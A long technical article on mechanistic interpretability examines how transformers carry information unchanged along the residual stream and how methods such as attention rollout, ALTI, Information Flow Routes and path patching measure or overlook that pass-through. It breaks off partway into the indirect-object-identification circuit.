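# Do interpretability methods overlook information that passes through a model unchanged?

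## How information passes through a transformer unchanged

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a network's internal computations to explain how it works. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines the standard form of explanation, a circuit, as a subgraph of the model's computation whose nodes are components or learned features and whose edges are the flow of information between them. But every layer of a standard transformer also passes on its own input unaltered, alongside whatever it has computed. No component changes this passed-on input, so an explanation made of components can easily leave it out.

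### The parts, and the bare x

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. The embedding is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. It is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output.

A layer has two blocks. The attention block contains several attention heads that work in parallel. For each position, a head computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, mixes their vectors using those weights, and adds a transformed version of the mix to the stream at the current position. Heads are the only parts that move information between positions. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to the resulting numbers, which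 are the block's neurons, and multiplies by a second matrix. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the stream into logits, one score for each candidate next token, and a further step turns the scores into probabilities.

Leaving normalisation aside for a moment, one layer computes

x_next = x + attention(x) + MLP(x + attention(x))

The first term on the right is the unmodified input, which the skip connection adds. Substituting the equation into itself layer by layer gives the form that Barez and colleagues use, in which the stream at any depth equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the blocks so far. A word's embedding is therefore still a term in the sum fifty layers later.

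### Where the bare x comes from

The skip connection in this form comes from image recognition. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, found that an ordinary 34-layer network made more errors on the ImageNet test (28.54%) than an 18-layer one (27.94%), and did worse on its own training data too. A deeper network should never do worse in training, since it could copy the shallow network and have the extra layers pass their input through unchanged, but training did not find that solution. They therefore had each small stack of layers learn only the difference F(x) between its input x and the desired output, and then added x back. A stack could now leave its input almost unchanged by keeping F(x) close to zero. With this change, the error of the 34-layer network fell to 25.03%. The learned differences also tended to be small, so much of each stack's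 output was simply its input.

The signal did not yet pass through unchanged, because a nonlinear function still acted on the sum after each addition. In *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) moved that function inside the block, so that only additions acted on the carried signal. Leaving this signal otherwise untouched is part of the reason deep networks train well, and they measured how much the error rises when something interferes with it. A 110-layer network had an error of 6.61% on CIFAR-10, a small image benchmark. Halving both the carried signal and the block's output raised this to 12.35%, and normalising after each addition raised it to 8.17%.

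Soon afterwards, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, proposed treating such a network as a collection of routes. The signal can enter or skip each block, so n blocks give 2^n routes from input to output. In a network with 54 blocks, more than 95% of the routes go through between 19 and 35 of them. Only one of the roughly 18 quadrillion routes skips all 54 and carries the input through unchanged, but counting routes is a poor way to judge their importance. When Veit and colleagues measured the training signal that reaches the input along single routes, it shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on the route, and relatively short routes supplied almost all of it.

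### Two layers, four routes

A network of two layers is small enough to write out in full. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, use this one:

G(x) = f1(f0(x) + x) + f0(x) + x

The first layer computes f0(x) and adds it to x. The second layer takes that sum, computes f1 of it, and adds the result to the sum. The input x therefore occurs four times in the formula, and giving each occurrence its own number separates the routes:

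f1(f0(x₃) + x₂) + f0(x₁) + x₀

| Occurrence | At the first layer | At the second layer |
|---|---|---|
| x₀ | skips | skips |
| x₁ | enters f0 | skips |
| x₂ | skips | enters f1 |
| x₃ | enters f0 | enters f1 |

Only x₀ is pure pass-through from input to output, but two other routes are pass-through for part of their length. On the x₂ route, the input reaches f1 by a direct path, meaning a route from a writer to a later reader that uses only skip connections. On the x₁ route, the output of f0 travels past f1 in the same way. From the next block on, the skip connection carries whatever a component has written. A method that handles x₀ correctly can therefore still mishandle the pass-through parts of x₁ and x₂.

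The four routes generally do not contribute four separate amounts. Suppose that f0 doubles its input, f1 squares its input, and x is 1. Then f1 receives 2 + 1 and returns 9, and G(x) is 9 + 2 + 1 = 12. The pure pass-through share is 1, but the 9 does not divide cleanly between the x that skipped f0 and the output of f0. From x alone, f1 would have returned 1, and from the output of f0 alone, it would have returned 4. The remaining 4 exists only because both arrived together, and any rule for dividing it is a convention.

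*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) brought this way of thinking to language models and gave the term "residual stream" its current use. The paper studies small transformers with attention blocks but no MLP blocks. When the attention weights are held fixed, the rest of such a model is linear, so the contributions of its routes add up exactly to the logits. The paper calls writing the model as this sum "path expansion". One term in the sum is the route from the embedding straight to the unembedding. This term depends only on the current token, so it can contribute only to statistics about which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" often following "Barack".

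The same linearity lets an analyst multiply one layer's output weights by a later layer's input weights, however far apart the layers are, to measure how strongly the later layer responds to what the earlier one wrote. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights. They are meaningful only because the residual stream carries the earlier layer's output to the later layer unchanged.

### What counts as unchanged

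People use "unchanged" for three different situations. Only one is strictly pass-through, where a vector stays in the residual stream at its own position while blocks add other vectors to the stream. No component has to carry the vector forward, but it isn't guaranteed to last. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads read a piece of information and write its negative, which would remove it from the stream.

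Information copied by an attention head is not pass-through, because the head's weights produce the copy, however closely it resembles the original. In the prompt "Mary gave the book to", the embedding of "Mary" sits at the first position, and the model computes its prediction from the stream at the last. No skip connection links the two positions, so "Mary" can affect the next word only if at least one head carries the information across. Such copying is common. In a one-layer model with 12 heads, Elhage and colleagues counted 10 that mainly copy, though they warn that no definition of copying is fully satisfactory. A head can even attend to its own position, in which case it writes a transformed duplicate next to the original, and only the original is pass-through.

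In a language model, pure pass-through can carry only the last token's own embedding from input to output. Anything that depends on earlier words has gone through at least one attention head, and can travel unchanged only before, between and after those heads.

Some components output almost nothing on particular prompts. Many heads attend to a resting position, often the first token, when what they respond to is absent. Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, behave like this. The vector they pick up at the resting position is small, so the stream is nearly the same after the head as before it. The same head may write a great deal on another prompt, but the skip connection carries x in both cases.

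### Normalisation, and models without a bare x

A block rescales the vector it reads from the stream before processing it. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies learned scales. A common variant skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. The original Transformer normalised the stream itself after every addition, but modern models usually normalise only the input to each block, which keeps "an uninterrupted additive path through depth" (*Hierarchical Residuals*, 2026).

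In a modern model, the carried vector stays intact in the stream, but each component that reads the stream receives the vector divided by a number that depends on everything else in the stream. A vector of length 1 is half the size of a stream of length 2, and a twentieth of the size of a stream of length 20. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes how the stream's magnitude rises with depth and each layer's share of it shrinks. "Unchanged" therefore has to mean unchanged in direction, before rescaling. Analysts commonly fold the fixed parts of normalisation into the neighbouring weights and treat the divisor as a constant for a given input. This is reasonable for describing a single run, but less reliable for experiments that replace part of the stream, because the replacement can change the divisor for everything else.

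Some recent models don't carry x forward unchanged. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps several parallel streams at each position and, at every layer, mixes them with a learned matrix before adding the block's output. The design comes from *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which requires the matrix's entries to be non-negative and each row and column to sum to one. Because the columns sum to one, mixing preserves the sum of the streams. Their average therefore still follows the old rule, previous value plus a scaled block output, even though the contents of individual streams blend. But an analyst can't rely on the average alone, because each block reads its own weighted combination of the streams, which may differ from the average. One reason to expect the mixing to stay is that when Xie and colleagues switched on the parts of an earlier, unconstrained version one at a time, the mixing matrix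 alone accounted for 0.022 of the total 0.027 improvement in training loss.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses Attention Residuals, which departs further from the standard residual stream. In the full version, as *Depth Memory* (2026) describes it, the model stores the embedding and each layer's output separately, and every layer takes as input a weighted sum of these vectors, using its own weights. The stored vectors never change, but a layer may give any of them a weight near zero, so researchers need to check which layers receive the information as well as whether it is still present. According to *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026), researchers have only begun to examine how trained models use their multiple streams.

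### Four ways to overlook it, and one way to overdo it

Notation is part of the difficulty in the plain architecture. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (Taylor, 2024) recommends transformer diagrams in which every operation is a shape except the identity, which is a line with no shape on it. This is mathematically correct, but it leaves nothing for the identity that anyone would think of attaching a number to.

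The two-layer example shows the four ways a method can overlook pass-through. First, its graph may contain f0 and f1 but no line that runs past them. Second, the graph may include that line, but the procedure scores only f0 and f1. Third, the method may compute a score for pass-through but not report it, as when a ranking of the most important components omits the x₀ term that went into the total. Fourth, the method may credit pass-through to a component. Suppose a researcher replaces the stream after the first layer, f0(x) + x, with its value from a different prompt. This changes both terms together. If the researcher then describes the effect as the first layer's contribution, they attribute to f0 an effect that may have come from the x that passed through the layer unchanged.

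Misplaced credit is the worst of these failures because it produces a specific, false statement about a component and leaves no visible gap. If a line or score is missing, a careful reader may notice that the parts don't add up to the whole. An unreported score can still be found in the data.

A method can also make the opposite error and miss a real intermediate step. Suppose that f0 erases a vector from the stream and writes back a nearly identical one, which it has computed from other information at that position. The stream looks the same before and after f0, so an analyst who compares the two will wrongly conclude that the original vector passed f0 unchanged. Changing that other information would reveal the error, because f0 would then write a different vector.

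## Methods that score the skip connection directly

An attention map leaves out the skip connection. The map is a grid with a row and a column for every token. The cell in row i and column j holds the weight that a head, or the average of a layer's heads, gives to token j when it updates token i. Each row adds up to 100%, but it doesn't fully account for the new vector at position i, because the layer also adds that position's old vector, x, which has no cell. The diagonal cell records only how much the heads attend to the token's own position, while the skip connection adds x in full regardless of what the heads do.

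Since 2020 several groups have put the missing connection back and given it a number. The hard part is choosing the number.

### An assumed half

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb should be singular, to agree with "key" rather than "cabinets". The model was right 96% of the time. To estimate how much each word mattered, they replaced the words one at a time with a placeholder and recorded how far the probability of the right answer fell. The rank correlation between these estimates and the attention weights was 0.69 in the first layer (1 would be perfect agreement, and 0 no relation), slightly negative in the third and fourth layers, and 0.29 in the last.

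Part of the trouble is that a vector in the fourth layer no longer stands for a single word, because earlier layers have mixed other words into it. To trace the mixture back to the input, Abnar and Zuidema needed a rule for each layer that included x. They wrote the layer as

V_next = V + AV = (A + I)V

Here V holds the vectors at all positions, A is the attention map, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. The rows of A and I each sum to 1, so the rows of A + I sum to 2. Halving it gives 0.5A + 0.5I, whose rows sum to 1. The method, attention rollout, multiplies these matrices from the first layer to the last to get each input word's share in each final vector. At the last layer, rollout's correlation with the placeholder test was 0.71.

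That is a large improvement, but the weight of one half comes from a simplification in the formula, not from a measurement. A head transforms the vectors before adding their weighted average, and the transformation can shrink or stretch them. The term AV leaves this step out, so the formula gives attention and the skip connection equal weight in every layer of every model.

An error in the share assigned to the skip connection at each layer compounds with depth. If that share is half at each of 12 layers, the route that uses only skip connections gets 0.5^12 of the total, or about 1 in 4,000. If the share is 80%, that route gets about 7%.

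Multiplying out the matrices makes the same problem visible in current models. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, expanded the product of (A + I) over all layers into

I + (all routes with one attention step) + (all routes with two) + ...

The first term, I, is the route that uses only skip connections. It is one of 2^N routes, and most of the others pass through attention in about half of the N layers. When Liang and colleagues computed the full rollout for Llama 3.2-3B and Qwen2-1.5B, it looked much the same for any text, with almost all the weight on a few unimportant tokens such as the start-of-text marker. Abnar and Zuidema had warned that rollout would favour early tokens in models like these, where each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it.

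Liang and colleagues then kept only the routes with a fixed number of attention steps, and the differences between texts reappeared. They trained an image classifier on maps from some models to recognise which text each map came from, then tested it on maps from another model. On Qwen2-1.5B, it identified 27.9% of texts from the full rollout, 52.6% from the one-step routes and 76.5% from the three-step routes. The test measures whether maps differ between texts and agree across models, not whether they describe a model correctly. The results do suggest that, under the equal-weight rule, the many long routes obscure the informative short ones.

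### Measuring the share

In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021), Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues measured the skip connection's contribution instead of assuming it. They studied BERT, a 2018 model that fills in masked words using the text on both sides, and its variant RoBERTa. Both use the older design, which normalises the stream itself after every addition.

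Their derivation starts from the sum that the attention block forms at position i, before normalisation:

y = x_i + a_i1 + a_i2 + ... + a_in

Each a_ij is the combined contribution of all the heads from token j, including the transformation. The normalisation divisor depends on all the terms together, but it is a fixed number once the run is finished, so normalisation can be applied to each term separately. The block's output is therefore an exact sum of the normalised terms, plus a constant that Kobayashi and colleagues set aside.

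They grouped the terms into two vectors. The context part, c, adds up everything that comes from other tokens. The preserved part, p, is everything that comes from the token itself: x_i through the skip connection, plus a_ii, which the heads fetch from the token's own position. The context-mixing ratio compares their lengths:

r = ‖c‖ / (‖c‖ + ‖p‖)

If c has length 1 and p has length 4.3, r is 1 / 5.3, or about 19%. This is close to the average they found for BERT-base on 992 passages from Wikipedia. They also calculated the ratio in ways that leave out parts of the block:

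| What the calculation includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Lengths of the vectors that attention brings | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights, with an equal weight for the skip connection | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Lengths, with the skip connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Lengths, with the skip connection and normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Other tokens supply less than a fifth of a token's new vector in BERT when the skip connection and normalisation are counted along with attention. Someone reading the attention maps alone would conclude that they supply almost all of it. The skip connection accounts for most of the difference, and normalisation lowers the share by a few more points. The share varies little between training runs, averaging 17.5% across 25 copies of BERT-base trained from different random starting points, with a standard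 deviation of 0.4 points.

Ratios for individual tokens in BERT-base varied widely around the average, from 1.3% to 61.3%, and later layers generally mixed less than earlier ones. Masked positions were an exception, with ratios of 19–30% in the middle and later layers, against 15–20% for tokens overall. This makes sense because the model has to predict a masked word from the words around it.

Larger BERT models also mix less per block. The ratio is 37.3% with two layers, 26–27% with four, about 19% with eight or twelve, and 14.9% with twenty-four. In RoBERTa, the ratio instead rises from 16.2% with twelve layers to 19.7% with twenty-four. The BERT models also differ in width, so their trend is weak evidence about the effect of depth.

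Kobayashi and colleagues give two reasons why attention adds so little. The first is that the heads' transformation shrinks vectors, to an estimated 0.88 of their length on average in BERT-base. This can't be the general explanation, because they estimate that it stretches vectors to 1.30 times their length in RoBERTa-base, which has the lower mixing ratio. The second reason is that heads put much of their attention on frequent tokens whose transformed vectors are small, so even a large attention weight on them adds little.

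The other 81.2% in BERT-base includes a_ii, which the heads have transformed, so it is not all pass-through. The measurement also leaves out the MLP block that follows the attention block.

The ratio also doesn't measure how much of the original word survives, because the vector x_i at the eighth layer already holds whatever the first seven layers gathered from the context. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) makes this objection, and the compounding above supports it. At 80% per block, the starting vector's share falls to about 7% after 12 blocks, so a model that mixes little in each block can still mix a great deal overall.

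The same paper tested whether scores of this kind credit the right word. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", only "pictures" requires "do" rather than "does". The paper masked the verb and measured how much credit each method gave to the deciding word at each layer. It also used a separate classifier to measure how well the vector at the masked position encoded singular or plural at each layer. A good score should rise and fall with the classifier's success.

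For pretrained BERT, lengths from attention alone had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the classifier. Adding the skip connection lowered it to −0.35, and adding both the skip connection and normalisation gave 0.12. Including more of the block's arithmetic therefore made the scores a worse guide to where the model used the deciding word. One reason is that the scores for a sentence sum to one, so when the skip connection gives most of the total to the masked position itself, little is left for "pictures" or any other word.

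The paper's alternative, Value Zeroing, gives the skip connection no score. It leaves x in place, replaces what the heads read from one word with zeros while keeping the attention weights fixed, and measures how much the layer's output changes direction. Its correlation with the classifier was 0.65. A further test compared each method's ranking of the words with the effect of blanking them out of the input. Value Zeroing scored 0.26, and the lengths with skip connection and normalisation scored −0.08. Neither score is high, but Value Zeroing did better by measuring what one word adds to x, rather than how large that addition is relative to x, as the mixing ratio does.

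### Closeness to the sum

Lengths have another weakness, which is that they ignore direction. Two long vectors that point opposite ways cancel, yet each gets a high score. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, proposed scoring each vector by how close it is to the total. Their method is called ALTI, for Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions. If y is the sum of several vectors and z is one of them, then

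closeness(z) = ‖y‖ − ‖y − z‖, or zero if this is negative

Leaving z out of the sum y gives y − z, so z's closeness is how much this shortens the sum. Length here is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries, which keeps a few unusually large entries from dominating. Dividing each closeness by the total closeness gives shares that sum to 1.

Suppose the skip connection carries (4, 0) and a block adds (0, 1). The sum is (4, 1), which has length 5, measured by adding the absolute values of the entries. Without the block's output the length would be 4, and without the carried vector it would be 1. Each closeness score is the resulting drop in length, so the block scores 1 and the skip connection scores 4, which is 80% of the total.

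If the block instead adds (−1, 0), it erases a quarter of the carried vector, and the sum is (3, 0), with length 3. Leaving out the block's output would make the sum longer, so ALTI gives the block zero and the skip connection 100%. Comparing lengths would have given the block 20%. ALTI thus fixes one fault but introduces another, because a block that only removes information gets a score of zero. Both methods also miss a block that erases a vector and writes back a near copy, because its total output is close to zero.

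ALTI still picked out influential words much better than its predecessors. Ferrando and colleagues removed the words that each method ranked highest and measured how far the probability of BERT's original prediction fell. On short film reviews, the average drop was 0.074 for rollout and 0.134 for Kobayashi's lengths combined across layers in the same way. Closeness, which also takes direction into account, gave 0.300 with ordinary Euclidean lengths and 0.317 with absolute values, so nearly all of the gain came from including direction.

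### Information Flow Routes

*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) uses closeness to draw a graph of how a model arrives at a single prediction. The nodes are token states, the vectors at each position after each attention block and after each full layer. The edges are the operations that produce each state. A state after an attention block has incoming edges from every position the heads read, and a skip edge from the previous state at its own position. A state after an MLP block has two incoming edges, one for the MLP and one for the skip connection. Every edge gets a closeness score, and the scores of the edges into a node sum to 1.

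The procedure starts from the final state at the last position. It keeps the incoming edges that score above a threshold, such as 0.01 or 0.04, moves to the states at their other ends, and repeats until it reaches the input. This takes one run of the model. It needs no contrast prompt, unlike activation patching, which replaces internal values with values from a different prompt.

Pass-through can therefore appear in the finished diagram with a measured weight. The method separates it most cleanly at the MLP blocks. At the attention blocks, the method scores the skip connection but then adds that score to the scores of any heads that attend to the same position, since all of these edges connect the same two states. Kobayashi's preserved part also combines the skip connection with attention to the same position.

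The clearest case of pass-through came from Llama 2-7B. Ferrando and Voita ran the model on 1,000 sentences of web text and, for each token, listed the importance of every attention head and MLP block. They plotted the lists so that similar ones lay close together. One group of 826 tokens stood apart, and 823 of them were the first period in their text. For these tokens, every head and MLP block in most layers scored near zero, and only the first few and last few layers contributed much. Even with the threshold at 0.01, the route through the middle of the network ran almost entirely along skip edges.

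The period doesn't have to end a sentence. In "For the second game in a row, St. Thomas ...", the first period is the one after "St", and it too serves as a second resting position for the attention heads. Until the last three layers, later tokens attend to it much as they attend to the marker that opens the text.

The first few layers have already rewritten the period's embedding, so the middle layers carry a different vector. Ferrando and Voita cite work by Nicola Cancedda suggesting that an early MLP block writes a particular signal into that vector. If that signal is very large, every later update will look small next to it, and a near-zero score won't show that the later blocks were idle.

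Resting positions also distort attention maps in newer models. *SinkRouter* (2026) found that in Llama-3.1-8B, the opening marker could get more than 50 times the weight of the next most attended token. Heads pick up a vector close to zero from the marker, and those that attend mostly to it write much smaller updates, leaving the stream close to x. An attention map would show a strong connection to the marker even though heads copy almost nothing from it.

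The lists that revealed the first-period effect include only heads and MLP blocks, although the method also scores the skip edges. This omission did little harm, because the scores into each state sum to 1, so when every listed component is near zero, the skip connection must have nearly all of the total. But the paper also ranks a model's most important heads, and readers can't tell from that ranking whether even the top head in a layer is minor compared with what the layer passed on unchanged.

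### Whether a small update matters

All of these scores except Value Zeroing compare sizes or closeness within a single sum, so a block that adds little by these measures can still change the model's answer. Suppose the stream at the last position has length 20 and the final block adds an update of length 1. By length, the update's share is 1/21, or just under 5%. The leading candidates for the next word are "Mary" and "John", and the gap between their logits depends on how far the final vector extends in one particular direction. If the carried vector extends 0.2 along that direction towards "Mary" and the update extends 0.5 towards "John", the model will answer "John", because nearly all of the carried vector's length is irrelevant to the choice. Normalisation divides the 0.2 and the 0.5 by the same amount, so it doesn't change the winner.

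Measurements on more recent models suggest that this gap between size and influence is common. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) divided the length of each layer's update by the length of the stream it was added to, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B on school maths problems. This relative size held steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. Some decline is expected because the stream grows with depth, but steady growth alone wouldn't cause a sharp drop halfway through. The 8B and 405B versions behaved similarly. In the Qwen 3 models, the relative size fell less in the later layers, and the 32B model was an exception that used all its layers.

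Csordás and colleagues then skipped single layers and ran the rest of the model. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what later layers computed or on the predictions for later tokens. But these layers, which a ranking by size would have put near the bottom, were as important as the early ones for predicting the very next token.

Late layers can also overturn a right answer. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), Curth, Lawrence and colleagues gave family puzzles ("Gregory is Stella's son", and so on) to models of up to 14 billion parameters. They applied the unembedding matrix to the stream at intermediate layers to see what each model would answer if it stopped there. On ten-step puzzles, Phi-4-Reasoning had the right answer up to 50% of the time at some intermediate layers but only 10% of the time at the final layer, where its top prediction was often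 a blank line. Curth and colleagues attribute this partly to the prompts, which lacked the format the model had learned to expect in later training. An analyst who assumed that the last layers passed the right answer through unchanged would have been wrong about the output.

Size is sometimes a useful guide to effect on the output. *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (2026) approximates each layer's update with a simple function of the token's own vector, then examines the part the approximation misses. When a simple linear function fits well, the size of the missed part often tracks how much the output changes. More flexible functions can fit better but lose this relationship, so it has to be checked for each way of splitting up an update.

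Closeness scores may also overstate pass-through in layers where the model is erasing old information. Csordás and colleagues found that, after an initial phase, most layers in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B write updates that point partly against the existing stream, which they interpret as erasing features. ALTI and Information Flow Routes tend to give a block a lower score when its update points this way, as in the example where the block added (−1, 0).

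A large carried vector doesn't necessarily hold much information either. Ferrando and colleagues note that vectors taken from random tokens in a transformer tend to point in similar directions, and Csordás and colleagues give this as the reason the stream is often nearly parallel at neighbouring layers. Any part of x that is the same for every text adds to its length but holds no information about the current prompt. These methods credit the skip connection for this part too, so a score of 80% can come from a vector that holds very little information about the words the model has just read.

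## Path patching and the direct path

The size of a carried vector doesn't show whether the model uses the information in it. Path patching tests this more directly by replacing the information on chosen routes and measuring how much the output changes. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) introduced the technique to measure how one attention head affects another head or the output. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended it to any set of routes, including those that use only skip connections.

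### A separate input for every route

The two-layer network from earlier has four routes, one for each place where x occurs in its formula:

f1(f0(x₃) + x₂) + f0(x₁) + x₀

Normally all four x's stand for the same input, but path patching separates them. Wherever one part of the network feeds two later parts, the software makes a copy for each, and it repeats this back to the input until every route starts from its own x. If all four x's are the same, the copied network gives exactly the original output.

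A hypothesis is then a list of the routes that matter. Those routes get the original prompt, and the rest get the contrast prompt. If the list is complete, the output shouldn't change.

Suppose again that f0 doubles its input, f1 squares its input, and x is 1, and let the contrast input be 2. The output is 12 when every route gets 1 and 42 when every route gets 2, so changing everything moves it by 30. Changing only some of the routes gives these results:

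| Routes that get the contrast input | Output | Movement | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₀ (skips both layers) | 13 | 1 | 97% |
| x₂ (skips f0, enters f1) | 19 | 7 | 77% |
| x₃ (enters both layers) | 28 | 16 | 47% |
| x₂ and x₃ | 39 | 27 | 10% |

The last column follows the definition that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use:

proportion explained = 1 − (average movement under the hypothesis) / (average movement when every route gets the contrast input)

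A score of 100% means the output never changed. A score of 0% means the hypothesis did no better than the claim that no route matters, and a bad enough hypothesis can score below zero. The percentages are not shares of a whole. Changing x₂ and x₃ separately moves the output by 7 and 16, a total of 23, but changing both together moves it by 27.

Path patching treats the skip connection like any other component. The first row tests pure pass-through, and the second tests whether f1 depends on the x that skipped f0.

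Path patching gives all the routes outside the hypothesis the same contrast prompt, which matters when a component erases what the skip connection carries. Suppose that f0 writes roughly −x, which nearly cancels the original x that passes f0 on the skip connection. The two routes still cancel if both get the contrast prompt, but if only one does, they no longer cancel and the output changes. A researcher may therefore leave out both routes together but neither one alone. The explanation then predicts the output correctly but omits the erasure. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues accept this because they make claims only about the prompts they test, and they wouldn't expect the two routes to cancel on every input.

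A real model has too many routes to test them all. GPT-2 small, the smallest of the GPT-2 language models OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. In each layer, a route can skip the attention block or go through one of the heads, and then skip or enter the MLP block. That makes 26 options per layer and 26^12, or about 95 quadrillion, routes, before counting token positions. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, left full path copying out of their experiments because it is often intractable. Researchers instead choose groups of routes to test, and their choices determine whether they test the direct path.

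### Induction heads

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did test it, on induction, where a model copies a continuation that appeared earlier in the text. Their test involves attention heads. Each head computes a query from the stream at the current position, and a key and a value from the stream at each position it can attend to. The better a key matches the query, the more weight that position gets. The head then copies the values in proportion to the weights.

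Take the prompt "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N". GPT-2 splits "Nathan" into "N" and "athan", and after the second "N" it predicts "athan" much more confidently than it would from "N" alone. The standard explanation, which Elhage and colleagues proposed, involves two heads:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head at "athan" attends one position back and adds a vector to the stream that marks "N" as the previous token.
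2. In a later layer, an induction head at the second "N" computes its query from "N". The query matches the key at "athan", because of the mark.
3. The induction head copies the value from "athan" to the current position, which raises the logit of "athan".

Under this explanation, the direct path in a two-layer model can carry the inputs to both the query and the value. The query needs only the embedding of the second "N", and the value needs only the embedding of "athan", so both can skip the first layer. Only the key needs a first-layer head.

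The test model had two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLP blocks. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the attention maps to identify one previous-token head and two induction heads. They ran the model on 100,000 passages of web text and measured its loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the actual next token. In this experiment, 0% marks the result when every route through the two induction heads receives the contrast text.

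| Input to the induction heads | First hypothesis | With routes through more first-layer heads |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 64.1% (direct path only) | 86.2% |
| Query | 48.7% (direct path only) | 72.6% |
| Key | 53.3% (previous-token head only) | 55.8% |
| All three restrictions together | 28.2% | 48.6% |

The direct path alone explained about two-thirds of the effect for the value and half for the query. Most of the improvement in the second column comes from the same tokens by an indirect path. Several first-layer heads attend partly to their own position and write transformed copies of the token there, which the induction heads have apparently learned to use along with the originals. The value therefore comes mostly from the token at that position, but only part of it arrives unchanged.

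In the test that produced the 64.1%, the duplicates came from a different text, so the induction heads received the right token by the direct path and a wrong one through the first-layer heads. Part of the missing 35.9% may come from this conflict rather than from anything the direct path lacked, so the 64.1% isn't the skip connection's share of the information. Measuring what the duplicates can do alone would require the reverse test, which cuts the direct path and keeps the routes through the heads.

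*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes a similar experiment on a model of the same design. Restricting the value to the direct path kept 90% of the induction heads' benefit, restricting the query kept 51%, and applying all the restrictions together kept 35%. The figure for the value is higher partly because this experiment compared average losses, so increases on some tokens cancelled decreases on others. It also covered only tokens after which induction tends to help. Adding the first-layer heads' usual attention to the same position and the one before it raised the figures to 97% for the value and 76% for the query.

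Some of the rest of the query came from a few first-layer heads that attend to every earlier copy of the current token. At "Democratic", for example, one attends to each previous "Democratic" in the text. First-layer heads in this model copy only embeddings, so the result is the same as if the head had attended only to its own position. With these heads modeled that way, and the two preceding tokens also included, the hypothesis kept 97% of the benefit for the query. The contents of the copied vector wouldn't show which of several possible positions it came from.

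Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also found that the direct path has a role the standard explanation omits. Letting the induction heads match on three recent tokens instead of one raised the combined score from 48.6% to 55.2%. They then noticed that one of the heads also attends to words that tend to recur, such as names, whether or not the current token matches. Its key must therefore depend on the token at the attended position as well as the one before it. Adding the routes that supply this token, by the skip connection and through the first-layer heads, brought the score to 73.5%. Because they added both kinds of route at once, the gain doesn't show how much the skip connection contributed.

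Even a perfect score wouldn't prove that the omitted paths do nothing. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compare this to a vote among identical voters, where any majority decides the result. If the direct path outweighed the paths that duplicate it, a hypothesis that listed only the direct path could score well even though the model was using both.

Induction in larger models can also copy information that no single embedding contains. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes copying one token at a time from copying the meaning of a whole word that the model has put together from several tokens. The direct path from the embedding can't be enough for the second kind, because the embedding of a word's last token doesn't include the tokens before it.

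### How "Mary" reaches the output

Wang and colleagues developed path patching to explain how GPT-2 small completes prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave "Mary" a higher logit than "John" 99.3% of the time, by an average of 3.56. Their contrast prompts were the same sentences with three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice.

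They worked backwards from the output. To measure how much a head affects the output without the help of other heads, they proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on the contrast prompt, and save what every head writes.
2. Run the original prompt again, with the chosen head's output replaced by its value from the contrast prompt. Hold every other head at its original output, but let the MLP blocks and normalisation respond to the change.
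3. Record the final stream, and see how far the logit difference between the two names has moved.

To measure the effect on another head's query, key or value, they record that input instead and feed it to the head in one more run.

The circuit has 26 heads, half of which determine where attention goes. Three duplicate-token heads, two previous-token heads and four induction heads together detect that "John" occurs twice, and their output mainly encodes where it occurs. Four S-inhibition heads (S is for "subject") move this information to the last position, where it steers attention away from "John".

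The other 13 heads act on the names themselves. Three name movers attend to "Mary" from the last position and copy it there. Two negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to. Eight backup name movers mostly take over when researchers disable the first three.

No head in the circuit writes anything at the position of "Mary". The name's journey, as the circuit describes it, is short:

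- The model looks up the embedding of "Mary", and the first layer adds to it.
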